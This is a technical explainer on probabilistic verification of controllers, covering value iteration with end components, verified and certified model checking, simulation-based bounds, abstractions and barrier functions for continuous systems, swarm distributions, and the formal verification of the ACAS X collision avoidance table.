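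End components can prevent the upper values from falling. Take the motor with the cut-out and an operator who may override. The warm and hot states form an end component, because the motor can alternate between them forever if the operator lets it rest. The worst-case equation for the hot state is

x(hot) = max { 0.95 · x(hot) + 0.01, x(warm) }

If both states start at 1, they remain at 1, because the hot state's value is computed from the warm state's, and the warm state's value is computed from both. Any shared value from 0.2 to 1 satisfies the equations, but the true worst case is 0.2. An upper bound of 1 is correct but useless, and the program would never stop.

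For the maximum probability, merging each end component into a single state and removing the actions that only lead back into it solves this problem. The states can be merged because a policy can move from any one of them to any other with certainty, so they all have the same maximum. For the motor, the merged state keeps one action, an override while hot, and its equation is x = 0.95 · x + 0.01. The upper values now fall towards 0.2 while the lower ones rise towards it, and the gap is below 0.001 in every state after 141 sweeps.

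When computing the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state, the algorithm assigns 0 to any end component outside the unsafe states, since some policy can stay there forever. To find the largest end components, the algorithm deletes every action that might leave the current set of states and splits what remains into parts whose states can all reach one another. It repeats both steps on each part until nothing changes.

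Finding the states to merge is harder if the model is a game between the controller and an opponent. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) explains that the right groups depend on values the program is still computing, and solves this by grouping states temporarily during the run.

Other methods also give a reliable stopping rule. *Sound Value Iteration* computes, alongside the usual values, the probability that the outcome is still undecided after k steps. After 241 sweeps of "always work", this probability is 0.098, so the user could tell that 0.902 is not the final answer. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) guesses a value for a state and tests whether the true value is above or below the guess.

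### Who checks the checker?

A correct algorithm can still be implemented incorrectly. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler, 2025) distinguishes programming bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faults in external software. Even methods meant to repair value iteration have had such problems. The published pseudocode for one sound method left out a detail, an omission that causes problems on only one model in a standard benchmark collection. In the Modest Toolset, another model checker, the interval iteration code for expected rewards failed to converge on some inputs.

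In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) verify the program that computes the bounds. They use Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a person supplies the main steps of a proof and a small trusted core checks every inference. They first prove that interval iteration gives correct bounds and converges when the arithmetic is exact. They then refine the algorithm in small steps, with a proof for each, into code in LLVM, a low-level language that a compiler turns into machine instructions.

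Computers usually store probabilities as floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits, so the verified code rounds every lower value down and every upper value up to keep the bounds valid. By the final theorem, the true minimum or maximum probability lies between the two computed numbers. The theorem does not guarantee that these numbers are close, because rounding could leave a gap, but they were close in every experiment.

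Kohlen and colleagues put this code into the Modest Toolset and ran it on 49 benchmark problems with between one million and 100 million states. It was about as fast as the existing unverified versions, though one of them used about 20 per cent less memory. The proof covers the iteration, but unverified code still reads the model, converts its probabilities to floating-point numbers and merges the end components. Kohlen and colleagues proved that the merging preserves the probabilities, but they have not yet verified the code that does it.

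The alternative is to leave the model checker unverified and have it produce a certificate, a short proof of its answer that a separate program can check. For an upper bound on the risk, the certificate needs only one number per state. The checker applies one sweep of value iteration to these numbers and confirms that none increases. If none does, every number is at least the true maximum probability, because value iteration from 0 starts below the certificate, never rises above it, and converges to the true probability.

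For the motor with the cut-out and the operator, a valid certificate assigns 0.2 to cool, warm and hot, 1 to overheated and 0 to switched off. The hot state passes because 0.95 · 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.2. If the certificate assigned 0.19 instead of 0.2, one sweep would raise the hot state's value to 0.1905 and the checker would reject the certificate. A hard bound has the same kind of certificate, with 0 for every state in an invariant set that contains no unsafe state.

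A sweep alone cannot confirm a lower bound. Under "rest when hot", a sweep leaves the value 0.5 for cool, warm and hot unchanged, although the real probability of overheating is 0. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes each state's distance to the target in the certificate, much like the distances from the backward search. A state with a positive lower bound must have a finite distance, which rules out the false 0.5. For a lower bound on the maximum probability, the distances may use only actions that keep the claimed values from falling.

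Chatterjee and colleagues extended Storm to produce certificates and built a checker that they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic often gave invalid certificates, so they changed interval iteration to round in safe directions and to mix the new values with the old in each sweep. Together, this version and an exact method certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Checking the certificates also exposed bugs in the new Storm code during development.

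Producing a certificate usually took less than twice as long as the plain calculation for the exact method, and 1.5 to 4 times as long for interval iteration. Also running the verified checker roughly doubled the total time for the exact method and caused some more runs to exceed the limits. Producing a certificate typically took at most a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, while runs on models with more than ten million states usually ran out of time. The checker uses exact fractions, but the code that builds the model from its description and the code that reads the files remain unverified.

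For a small or medium controller, certificates let a customer or regulator check the result without trusting the tool that produced it. They also catch mistakes in handling end components, which the verified iteration does not. The verified iteration is the better choice for models with tens of millions of states.

Researchers have begun to extend both approaches. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers several requirements at once, including conditions that must recur forever. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026) formalises in Isabelle another method of analysing Markov chains.

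### State explosion

When a system has several parts, their state counts multiply. A robot with ten of the original motors has 4¹⁰ states, or about one million. With twenty motors there are about 1.1 trillion, and storing one 8-byte number for each would take 8.8 terabytes. If the policy is fixed, the verifier only has to build the states reachable under it. If every motor starts cool and follows "rest when hot", twenty motors have at most 3²⁰ reachable states, or about 3.5 billion.

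Symbolic model checking stores sets of states and tables of probabilities as decision diagrams, which store repeated parts only once, instead of listing the states one by one. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) cites an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol whose models had more than ten billion states. Decision diagrams work well when a model is highly regular, but a policy table with an irregular pattern of actions may compress poorly.

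Decision diagrams also make the checker more complicated. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker with a second module that checks the sequence of operations the solver performed on its diagrams. This model checker does not handle probabilities, so it can support only hard safety bounds. Verifying parts of a controller separately is another way to reduce the model's size. For continuous motion, a finite state may stand for a cell of positions and speeds.

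### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking replaces the calculation over all states with simulation. The verifier runs the closed-loop system many times, counts the failures and derives a bound that holds with a stated confidence. Memory is rarely a problem, because the simulator stores only the current state of each run.

Suppose that N independent runs produce no failure. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.001 and N = 2,995, that chance is just under 0.05. After 2,995 runs without a failure, one can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001. A limit of one in a million needs about three million such runs, and one in a billion needs about three billion.

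The confidence level describes how often the procedure would give a misleading result. Under the "always work" policy, a four-step run from the cool state has a true failure probability of 0.001436. This is above the limit, yet 2,995 runs would show no failure about 1.4 per cent of the time. With three-step runs the probability is 0.0004, which meets the limit, but there is a 70 per cent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 runs. The verifier would then need more runs to establish the bound. The recursion calculates both probabilities with a few multiplications and no sampling error.

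Kwiatkowska and colleagues consider simulation particularly suitable for Markov chains and requirements with a time limit. Without a time limit, a run that has not failed when the simulation stops might still fail later. If the model leaves choices open, the simulator has to make them somehow, and simulating an operator who overrides at random gives little information about the worst possible operator. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) combines sampling with upper and lower bounds to handle such choices, and it too has to treat end components specially.

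Simulation cannot establish a hard bound without further assumptions about the model. A failure with probability one in a billion would almost certainly not occur in 2,995 runs, but a graph search would find it as easily as any other transition.

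## Extending the bound to continuous motion

The motor has four states, and a program can check each of them. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so the solver computes the policy on a grid of points, and the controller looks up the entry for the nearest point or interpolates between entries. A bound for the grid points does not by itself apply to the positions between them. If the grid points are at whole metres, a pillar between 2.3 and 2.7 metres contains no grid point, so the finite model has no unsafe state there.

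Suppose that a robot drives along a corridor, and x is its sideways distance from the centre line in decimetres. At each step the policy steers the robot back by a fifth of this distance, and bumps in the floor shift it by a random amount w. The closed-loop system is

x′ = 0.8x + w

where x′ is the next position. The robot hits a wall when |x| reaches 10. Stochastic reachability is the study of how probable such events are in systems with continuous states.

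The earlier recursion for failure within a time limit still applies, but the sum over next states becomes an integral. If p_k(x) is the probability of hitting a wall within k steps from x, then for any x between the walls

p_k(x) = ∫ p_{k−1}(x′) · t(x′ | x) dx′

where t(x′ | x) is the probability density of the next position. This integral rarely has an exact solution, and a program cannot evaluate it at infinitely many points. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, show that the two main methods, finite abstractions and barrier functions, both approximate this recursion. An abstraction replaces p_k with a finite list of numbers, while a barrier function yields a formula that provably stays above it.

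### Dividing the space into cells

An abstraction treats each cell of the space as one state. Let the cells be 1 decimetre wide, and let w be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The probability of moving to another cell then depends on where in the present cell the robot is. For the cell between 0 and 1, the main probabilities are:

| Next cell | From x = 0 | From x = 1 | Range over the whole cell |
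|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 0.023 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 to 0.023 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.477 | 0.055 | 0.055 to 0.477 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.477 | 0.601 | 0.477 to 0.683 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.023 | 0.336 | 0.023 to 0.336 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.00003 | 0.008 | 0.00003 to 0.008 |

The value 0.683 occurs at x = 0.625, where the expected next position is the middle of the target cell. Checking only the two ends of the cell would miss it.

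A finite model with such ranges is an interval MDP. *A Stability-Based Abstraction Framework for Reach-Avoid Control of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2024) defines it by its states, its actions, and a lower and an upper limit on every transition probability. An adversary picks the actual probabilities, which must lie within these limits and sum to 1. Fixing the policy leaves one action per cell, but the adversary still chooses the probabilities. If the policy takes different actions in different parts of a cell, the ranges must cover the transition probabilities under all of those actions.

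Value iteration on this model needs one extra calculation per cell to find the adversary's worst choice. This calculation first gives every next cell its lowest probability. It then adds probability to the most dangerous cell until it reaches its upper limit, moves on to the next most dangerous, and stops when the total is 1. In the table, the lowest probabilities sum to 0.555. The adversary adds 0.008 to the cell from 2 to 3, which is closest to a wall, then 0.314 to the cell from 1 to 2 and 0.023 to the cell from −2 to −1. The remaining 0.1 goes to the two inner cells.

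This gives a valid upper bound on the risk, because the adversary's options include the true probabilities from every position in the cell. However, the bound is pessimistic because the adversary uses probabilities from different positions at once. The robot's probability of entering the cell between 1 and 2 is 0.336 only at x = 1, and its probability of entering the cell between −2 and −1 is 0.023 only at x = 0. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) proposes a more general abstraction that gives tighter bounds.

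An adversary that minimises the risk gives a lower bound in the same way. *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2022) proves that the true probability for the continuous system lies between the two bounds. The bounds are informative only if the ranges are narrow. *Specification-Guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) points out that one can always build a trivial abstraction in which every range runs from 0 to 1.

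Engineers can also use an interval MDP to compute a new policy. *Correct-by-construction reach-avoid control of partially observable linear stochastic systems* (2021) requires such a policy to be robust against all probabilities in the ranges. *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) shows that analysing the finite model is then enough to solve the continuous control problem. If the noise distribution is unknown, engineers can estimate the ranges from samples, as *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does for linear systems. The bound then holds only with a stated confidence, and the ranges also reflect incomplete knowledge of the real system.

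### The error bound and the number of cells

An older kind of abstraction uses single probabilities instead of ranges. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani (2014), in *Formal Abstractions for Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Systems*, picks one representative point in each cell and computes the transition probabilities from that point. One absorbing state represents everything outside the safe set. The result is an ordinary Markov chain, which a tool such as PRISM can check. Its probability of staying safe differs from the true one by at most

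N · h · L · δ

N is the number of steps, δ is the diameter of the largest cell, and L is the length, area or volume of the safe set. The constant h describes the smoothness of the dynamics. If two starting points are a distance d apart, their densities for the next state differ by at most h · d at any point.

The proof bounds the error at each step of the recursion. Two points in the same cell are at most δ apart, so their densities differ by at most h · δ at each possible next state. Integrating this difference over the safe set gives an error of at most h · L · δ per step, so the error over N steps is at most N · h · L · δ.

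For the corridor, h is 0.774 and L is 20, so the bound for 100 steps is about 1,549 · δ. An error of at most 0.01 requires about 3.1 million cells, although the system has only one variable. The number is this high mostly because the formula assumes the largest possible difference in density at every point across the corridor. The densities for two nearby starting points differ noticeably only close to the robot's expected next position. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani also gives a bound that integrates the actual difference. This bound needs about 255,000 cells but takes more work to compute. An interval MDP needs no separate error term. According to *Beyond Interval MDPs*, this makes its results more accurate than those of an ordinary MDP with the error added afterwards.

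The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. A drone's position and velocity have six components, and dividing each into 100 intervals gives 10¹² cells, nearly as many as the robot with twenty motors has states. Halving the width of the cells in every dimension would multiply their number by 64.

Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani measured this growth on randomly generated linear systems with Gaussian noise. Each system followed the policy that minimises a quadratic cost, and had to keep every variable between −1 and 1 for 10 steps. The plots cover error bounds down to 0.1 in two and three dimensions and 0.2 in four, and their scales reach 10⁴ cells in two dimensions, 10⁷ in three and 10⁸ in four. An adaptive method, which repeatedly splits the cell with the largest error along its longest side, always needed fewer cells than a uniform grid. With the same number of cells, the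 uniform grid sometimes had an error bound above 1, which is useless because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

### Joint chance constraints

A designer may want the lowest-cost policy that completes a trip safely with some minimum probability α. This requirement is a joint chance constraint, because it applies to all steps of the trip together. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the usual method, which minimises the expected cost over all runs, including those that fail. Failed runs can have a low cost, so the resulting policy sometimes lowers the expected cost by causing a failure.

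In one simulation, a robot had to have a 0.6 probability of reaching a target within 15 steps without touching an obstacle. Under the standard policy, the average cost was 16.23 for successful runs and only 0.68 for failed runs, because the robot often stayed near its starting point instead of heading for the target. Schmid and colleagues instead minimise only the cost of successful runs. Under their policy, the average cost was 14.31 for successful runs and 6.75 for failed runs, because the robot now headed for the target even in the runs that failed.

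The method adds the accumulated cost to the state because the policy's actions must depend on the cost of the run so far. This turns the problem into a constrained MDP. The method can also exclude successful runs with very high costs from the calculation. Otherwise, the policy could lower its average cost by crashing whenever the cost of a run became high.

Schmid and colleagues prove that a policy with safety α on a regular grid has safety of at least about α − N · h · L · δ on the continuous system. This bound depends on the grid cells for position but not on those for accumulated cost. To guarantee α on the continuous system, the designer requires α + N · h · L · δ on the grid, which is possible only if the added term is less than 1 − α.

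The experiment is far from meeting this condition. The robot moves in a 10 by 10 area with cells 0.2 wide, and tracking accumulated cost brings the total to 562,500 states. Solving for one weighting of safety against cost took 80 to 110 seconds. The position noise has a variance of 0.025, so h is about 24 and the error term is roughly 15 · 24 · 100 · 0.28, or about 10,000. A useful guarantee from this theorem would require cells at least tens of thousands of times narrower. The reported safety figures are estimates from 1,000 simulated runs, and the transition probabilities also come from samples. In one environment, increasing the weight on safety raised the estimated probability of success from 0.46 to 0.96 and the cost of successful runs from 12.41 to 16.99.

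A discrete-time model records the robot's position only at each step, so the robot could cut through the corner of an obstacle between two safe positions. In their simulations, Schmid and colleagues therefore count a run as failed if the straight line between consecutive positions crosses an obstacle.

### Invariant sets

A certificate proves a bound for all positions at once, without dividing the space into cells. Suppose that the bumps in the corridor never shift the robot by more than 1. If |x| ≤ 5, then

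|x′| ≤ 0.8 · 5 + 1 = 5

so the set |x| ≤ 5 is invariant. A robot that starts in it never hits a wall, which is a hard bound with no time limit.

This proof assumes that the robot steers back by exactly 0.2x. With a policy table whose cells are 1 decimetre wide, the robot would instead steer back by 0.2 times the position of its cell's centre. A robot just short of 5 would use the entry for 4.5 and steer back by 0.9, so a bump of 1 could take it to almost 5.1. The set |x| ≤ 5 is therefore not invariant under the table. If we treat the rounding as an extra disturbance of at most 0.1, the proof works for the larger set |x| ≤ 5.5, because 0.8 · 5.5 + 1.1 = 5.5.

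A graph search on cells can find such a set automatically. With the exact steering rule and cells 2 decimetres wide, a robot in the cell from 4 to 6 can reach at most 0.8 · 6 + 1 = 5.8. The search therefore proves that |x| never exceeds 6, which is slightly weaker than |x| ≤ 5.

### Barrier functions

Gaussian disturbances have no maximum size, so from any position the robot has a positive probability of hitting a wall at the next step. No hard safety bound exists, but a barrier function can still prove a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The function assigns each state a non-negative number that is low at the start and high in every unsafe state, and its expected value must not grow too fast.

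For the corridor, take B(x) = x², which is 0 on the centre line and 100 at the walls. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance of w is 0.25, and the expected next value of B is

E[B(x′)] = 0.64x² + 0.25 ≤ B(x) + 0.25

The expected value of B therefore rises by at most 0.25 per step, or by at most 25 in 100 steps. Since B has to reach 100 for the robot to hit a wall, the probability of a collision within 100 steps is at most 25/100 = 0.25.

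The last step needs care because B might reach 100 and fall again before the end. Define M_k = B(x_k) + 0.25 · (100 − k), where k is the number of steps taken. The second term falls by 0.25 at each step, which offsets the largest possible expected rise in B. The expected next value of M is therefore never above its present value, which makes M a supermartingale. By Doob's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale starting at m has a probability of at most m/c of ever reaching c. M starts at 25 and is at least 100 whenever the robot hits a wall, so the probability of hitting a wall is at most 25/100, or one in four.

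*A Framework for Safe Probabilistic Invariance Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2024) traces the first barrier certificates for stochastic systems to this inequality. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) describes the relaxation that lets the expected value rise by a constant. A barrier function is the continuous counterpart of the finite certificate, which assigns each state a number that may not rise after a sweep of value iteration.

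After 400 steps, the bound from x² reaches 1 and is useless. No other function can give a bound below 1 for unlimited time, because the robot is certain to hit a wall eventually. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) explains that infinite-time guarantees of this kind require a stable system whose noise vanishes at its resting point. For example, if w has a standard deviation of 0.5 · |x|, a robot on the centre line stays there, and the expected next value of x² is 0.64x² + 0.25x² = 0.89x². A robot that starts at x = 1 therefore has a probability of at most 0.01 of ever hitting a wall.

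*Reachability Verification for Stochastic Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2023) calls the supermartingale requirement "rather restrictive in practice". It describes an alternative, the k-inductive certificate, which lets the expected value increase at some steps. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) reports that later work derived necessary and sufficient conditions by relaxing the Bellman equations.

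### Conservatism

A bound is conservative if it is valid but much higher than the true risk. The bound of 0.25 is extremely conservative for the original corridor with a constant standard deviation of 0.5. The robot's position at any step is Gaussian with a standard deviation below 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83, so the walls are at least 12 standard deviations away. Adding up the risks of all 100 steps shows that the true risk is below 4 × 10⁻³¹.

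| Barrier function | Largest expected growth per step | Bound for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| x² | plus 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x⁴ | plus 0.578 | 0.0058 |
| exp(0.72x²) | times 1.25 | 2.6 × 10⁻²² |

Most of the loss comes from the choice of function. At the walls, x² is 100, while x⁴ is 10,000 and the exponential is about 10³¹. Faster-growing functions therefore give much better bounds, even though their expected values also grow faster. Someone who had tried only x² might mistake a high upper bound for high risk and reject a safe controller.

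Finding a good function is usually harder than in this example. *ARCH-COMP25 Stochastic Models* (Abate et al., 2025) lists PRoTECT among the current tools for such problems. PRoTECT searches only for polynomial barrier functions, so it would not find the exponential in the table. It uses sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) uses dynamic programming to derive certificates that hold for a limited number of steps, and other methods train a neural network to serve as the certificate.

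Laurenti and Lahijanian conclude that abstractions can approximate the true probability as closely as desired by using smaller cells, which takes more computation, while barrier functions offer no such guarantee. For the corridor, however, using x⁴ as the barrier function gives a bound of 0.0058 with a few lines of algebra, while the abstraction needed 255,000 cells just to reduce its error term to 0.01. Which method works better depends on the system and on the barrier function someone finds.

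### Reachable distributions for swarms

A safety requirement for a swarm may limit how many robots are in one place at once. In an example from *Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties* (2024), at least 90 per cent of the robots must reach a goal, while at most 10 per cent may be in certain cells at any time.

If every robot follows the same policy π on a finite grid, let d(s) be the expected share of the swarm in cell s. The next distribution is

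d′(s′) = Σ d(s) · P(s′ | s, π(s))

The verifier treats the whole distribution as the state and checks which distributions are reachable. Since the shares can take any value between 0 and 1, the problem is again continuous, even though the grid is finite.

These are expected shares, and the actual shares vary. If each of 100 independent robots has a 0.1 probability of being in a restricted area, the expected share is 10 per cent, but more than 10 robots will be there about 42 per cent of the time.

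*Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* (2019) applies the certificate approach to a swarm on a grid with obstacles, where no cell may hold more than 30 per cent of the expected distribution. The designed chain settles with 22.5 per cent in each of four target cells, and its optimised convergence factor is 0.995. Checking the limit for a finite number of initial steps proves it for all time, because after those steps the distribution stays in an invariant set that satisfies the limit.

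*Distributional Reachability Analysis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Kaza, 2025) studies swarms whose transition probabilities are known only within ranges. In one test, 100 robots start evenly spread over a 10 by 10 grid and must form the letters "UP". An intended move succeeds with probability 0.75 to 0.85, and a robot slips with probability 0.10 to 0.20. No cell may hold more than 6 per cent of the swarm at any step. The program took 44.37 seconds on average to find a policy that puts over 90 per cent of the swarm in the target shape after 6 steps.

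This result is optimistic because it requires only that some probabilities within the ranges make the plan work. The program also relaxes the equations to make them easier to solve, so even this may not hold for the exact model. Kaza reports that the problem became infeasible when the upper limit on slipping rose to 0.25. But a wider range gives an optimistic method more options, so it should never make a feasible problem infeasible. The implementation may therefore differ from the stated problem.

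A second method by Kaza requires the plan to work for all probabilities in the ranges. It divides the set of possible distributions into small cells and works backwards from the target, adding a cell only if every possible next distribution lies in cells it has already accepted. It starts with every cell that touches the target, so it can accept distributions that end up slightly outside. To guarantee arrival in the target, it would have to start only with cells entirely inside the target.

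With three states and one fixed action, preparing the calculation took 8 seconds for a mesh with 10 divisions along each edge and 764 seconds for one with 60, which has 3,600 cells. An equally fine mesh for a grid with nine states would have 60⁸ cells, or about 170 trillion.

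## The ACAS X aircraft collision avoidance table

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose design began in the 1970s. Its advice comes from an MDP policy stored on a grid with seven variables, while the aircraft move continuously between the grid points.

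*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) proves each piece of advice safe in certain situations and compares the ACAS X policy with those situations. The FAA sponsored the work, and the ACAS X developers changed parts of the design in response to the results.

### How the table produces an advisory

Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision when they are within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The "ownship" is the aircraft that carries ACAS X, and the "intruder" is the one it must avoid. ACAS X can give the ownship's pilot 16 advisories, all vertical, or a "clear of conflict" message when no action is necessary. The designers specify how quickly they expect a pilot to respond. In the table below, g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 32.2 ft/s².

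| Advisory | Vertical speed allowed | Acceleration of at least | Delay of at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | zero or descending | g/4 | 5 s |
| Do not descend | zero or climbing | g/4 | 5 s |
| Maintain climb | present climb rate or more | g/4 | 5 s |
| Climb 1,500 | climbing at 1,500 ft/min or more | g/4 | 5 s |
| Strengthen climb 2,500 | climbing at 2,500 ft/min or more | g/3 | 3 s |

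The MDP contains the probabilities that the two aircraft climb, descend or turn, with and without an advisory. A near mid-air collision has a large negative reward. An advisory has a small negative reward, because pilots would stop trusting a system that interrupted them too often. The policy therefore allows some risk in exchange for fewer advisories, just as the motor's policy allowed some risk in exchange for more work.

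A solver computes a score for every advisory at every grid point before the system is installed. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the scores at the surrounding grid points. It sometimes adjusts the scores for factors outside the MDP, such as the distance to the ground or coordination with another aircraft that has ACAS X. It then selects the advisory with the highest score, and can issue a new one every second.

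Run 13, the development version that Jeannin and colleagues examined, has 45 relative altitudes, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 33 states of the previous advisory, 101 horizontal distances, 187 closing speeds and 37 angles, or 648,591,384,375 combinations. The system stores them as two much smaller tables. A timing table with 698,819 points covers the distance, closing speed and angle, and a second table with about 38 million points contains the scores.

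### The region where an advisory is safe

No proof can show that ACAS X prevents every near mid-air collision, because two aircraft at the same altitude may already be too close to manoeuvre. Jeannin and colleagues therefore ask from which positions and speeds following a given advisory prevents a near mid-air collision.

Take an ownship whose pilot receives an advisory to climb faster. Let v be its present vertical speed and u the speed the advisory requires, both relative to the intruder, and let a be the minimum acceleration in the table above. A pilot who does no more than necessary accelerates at a until the speed is u, and then holds that speed. After t seconds, the ownship's height relative to the intruder has increased by

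H(t) = v·t + ½·a·t² while t < (u − v)/a

H(t) = u·t − (u − v)²/(2a) from then on

This path is a parabola followed by a straight line. Every pilot who complies flies on or above it. If the intruder starts at horizontal distance r and relative height h, and the closing speed is s, the advisory is safe if

h < H(t) − 100 for every t ≥ 0 with |r − s·t| ≤ 500

In words, the intruder must be more than 100 ft below the path whenever the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally. For advisories to descend or to stop climbing, a is negative, and the intruder must be more than 100 ft above the path.

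If the pilot reacts late, the ownship may first accelerate the wrong way. The 2015 analysis allows for up to g/3 of this acceleration for 3 seconds, which can move the ownship 48 ft in the wrong direction and give it an unwanted vertical speed of about 1,900 ft/min. "Clear of conflict" counts as safe if some other advisory would still be safe after the ownship flew this way for one more second.

The formula covers only head-on encounters, but a change of coordinates extends it to aircraft that approach at an angle. If the intruder's straight path would pass 300 ft to one side of the ownship, the two are within 500 ft of each other only while the intruder is within √(500² − 300²) = 400 ft of its point of closest approach, so the condition uses 400 in place of 500. If the path passes more than 500 ft to the side, no near mid-air collision is possible.

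Jeannin and colleagues proved the safe regions correct in KeYmaera, a proof assistant for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. In their model, ACAS X either keeps its current advisory or chooses another whose safe region contains the current state. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move according to differential equations. This cycle may repeat any number of times. They proved that if the aircraft start in a safe region, a near mid-air collision never occurs in this model. The safe region serves as an invariant set, and the result is a hard bound with no time limit.

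The condition must hold for every t, which makes it slow to check at billions of grid points. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived a set of inequalities without t by following the edges of the forbidden zone along the path, and proved in KeYmaera that these are equivalent to the original condition. The comparison then needs only arithmetic at each grid point, with no simulation of future flight.

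### A harmful "do not climb" advisory

In one counterexample, the aircraft are 4,000 ft apart and flying head-on with a closing speed of 180 ft/s. The ownship is climbing at 3,000 ft/min, or 50 ft/s. The intruder is 1,200 ft above it and descending at the same rate. The table's advisory is "do not climb", and the pilot responds immediately with an acceleration of g/4, or 8.04 ft/s².

The aircraft pass each other after 4,000/180 = 22.22 seconds. Relative to the intruder, the ownship climbs at 100 ft/s now and at 50 ft/s once it is level, so v = 100, u = 50 and a = −8.04. The formula gives

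H(22.22) = 50 · 22.22 + 50²/(2 · 8.04) ≈ 1,266.5 ft

The intruder started 1,200 ft above the ownship, so the ownship passes only about 66 ft above it. Without the advisory, the ownship would have gained 100 · 22.22 = 2,222 ft relative to the intruder and passed about 1,020 ft above it.

The aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally from 19.4 to 25 seconds. The situation is worse at 20.9 seconds than at the moment of passing, because the level ownship is then at exactly the intruder's altitude and about 240 ft away. If it had continued to climb, it would have crossed the intruder's altitude after 12 seconds, while they were still 1,840 ft apart. It would then have been at least 744 ft above the intruder while they were within 500 ft horizontally.

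Jeannin and colleagues traced this advisory largely to an inaccurate estimate of the time until horizontal conflict, and the developers began to improve the timing components. A check that reused the designers' timing estimate might have missed this error. Simulation could also find such behaviour. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes a very similar "do not climb" case that the ACAS X team had also found independently by simulation.

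### Results for run 13

A grid point is a counterexample if its advisory fails the safety condition while another available advisory would satisfy it. If no advisory satisfies the condition, the point is unresolvable. The 2015 results put unresolvable points in the same category as safe ones:

| Pilot's delay | Counterexamples | Safe or unresolvable points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 15.16 billion (2.3%) | 633.43 billion (97.7%) |
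| none | 15.64 billion (2.4%) | 632.95 billion (97.6%) |

The 97.7 per cent is therefore the share of points where the table could not have done provably better, not the share where its advice is safe. Under slightly different assumptions, the 2016 paper counts between 10.4 and 13.5 billion unresolvable points.

Each grid point counts equally towards this figure, however often it occurs in flight, so the figure is not the probability of safe advice in an encounter either. The angles are 5 degrees apart, so at distances of 6,000 ft or more, only an intruder flying exactly head-on can come within 500 ft. 71 of the 101 distances are at least that large. As a result, no near mid-air collision is possible at about 68 per cent of all grid points, whatever the advisory. Counterexamples make up about 7.4 per cent of the other 205 billion points.

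The two papers also differ on how many points the comparison covered. The 2015 paper reports all 648.6 billion, while the 2016 paper limits the safe comparison to points where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", about 196 billion. The 15.16 billion counterexamples would be 7.7 per cent of the smaller total.

A counterexample does not necessarily lead to an accident, and some are much less serious than the "do not climb" case. In one, the intruder is 1,000 ft above the ownship and descending at 3,000 ft/min, 150 ft away horizontally and closing at only 20 ft/s. The table outputs "clear of conflict". If the pilot climbs for a second before receiving an advisory to descend, the aircraft end up 99.84 ft apart vertically, about two inches short of the 100 ft limit.

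### Advisories that a second advisory can correct

The pilot in the "do not climb" example still has time to recover. If the ownship starts accelerating after 10 seconds towards a climb of 1,500 ft/min, it will be about 125 ft above the intruder when they come within 500 ft horizontally, and the gap will then grow. The 2015 analysis nevertheless rejects the first advisory because it assumes that the pilot follows it forever.

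ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if the danger persists, so its designers considered the 2015 test too restrictive. In simulation, the full system resolved many of the counterexamples by issuing further advisories. Jeannin and colleagues therefore introduced a weaker condition in 2016. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe.

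To test this, they calculate the lowest and highest paths that a complying pilot could fly before the second advisory takes effect. They check whether the strongest advisory in the same direction would be safe forever from the end of the lowest path, and whether the strongest advisory in the opposite direction would be safe forever from the end of the highest path. If the first advisory is to climb, the same-direction advisory must take the ownship over the intruder, and the opposite advisory must take it under. Only one of the two needs to be safe, provided that the first advisory avoids a near mid-air collision until the second advisory takes effect.

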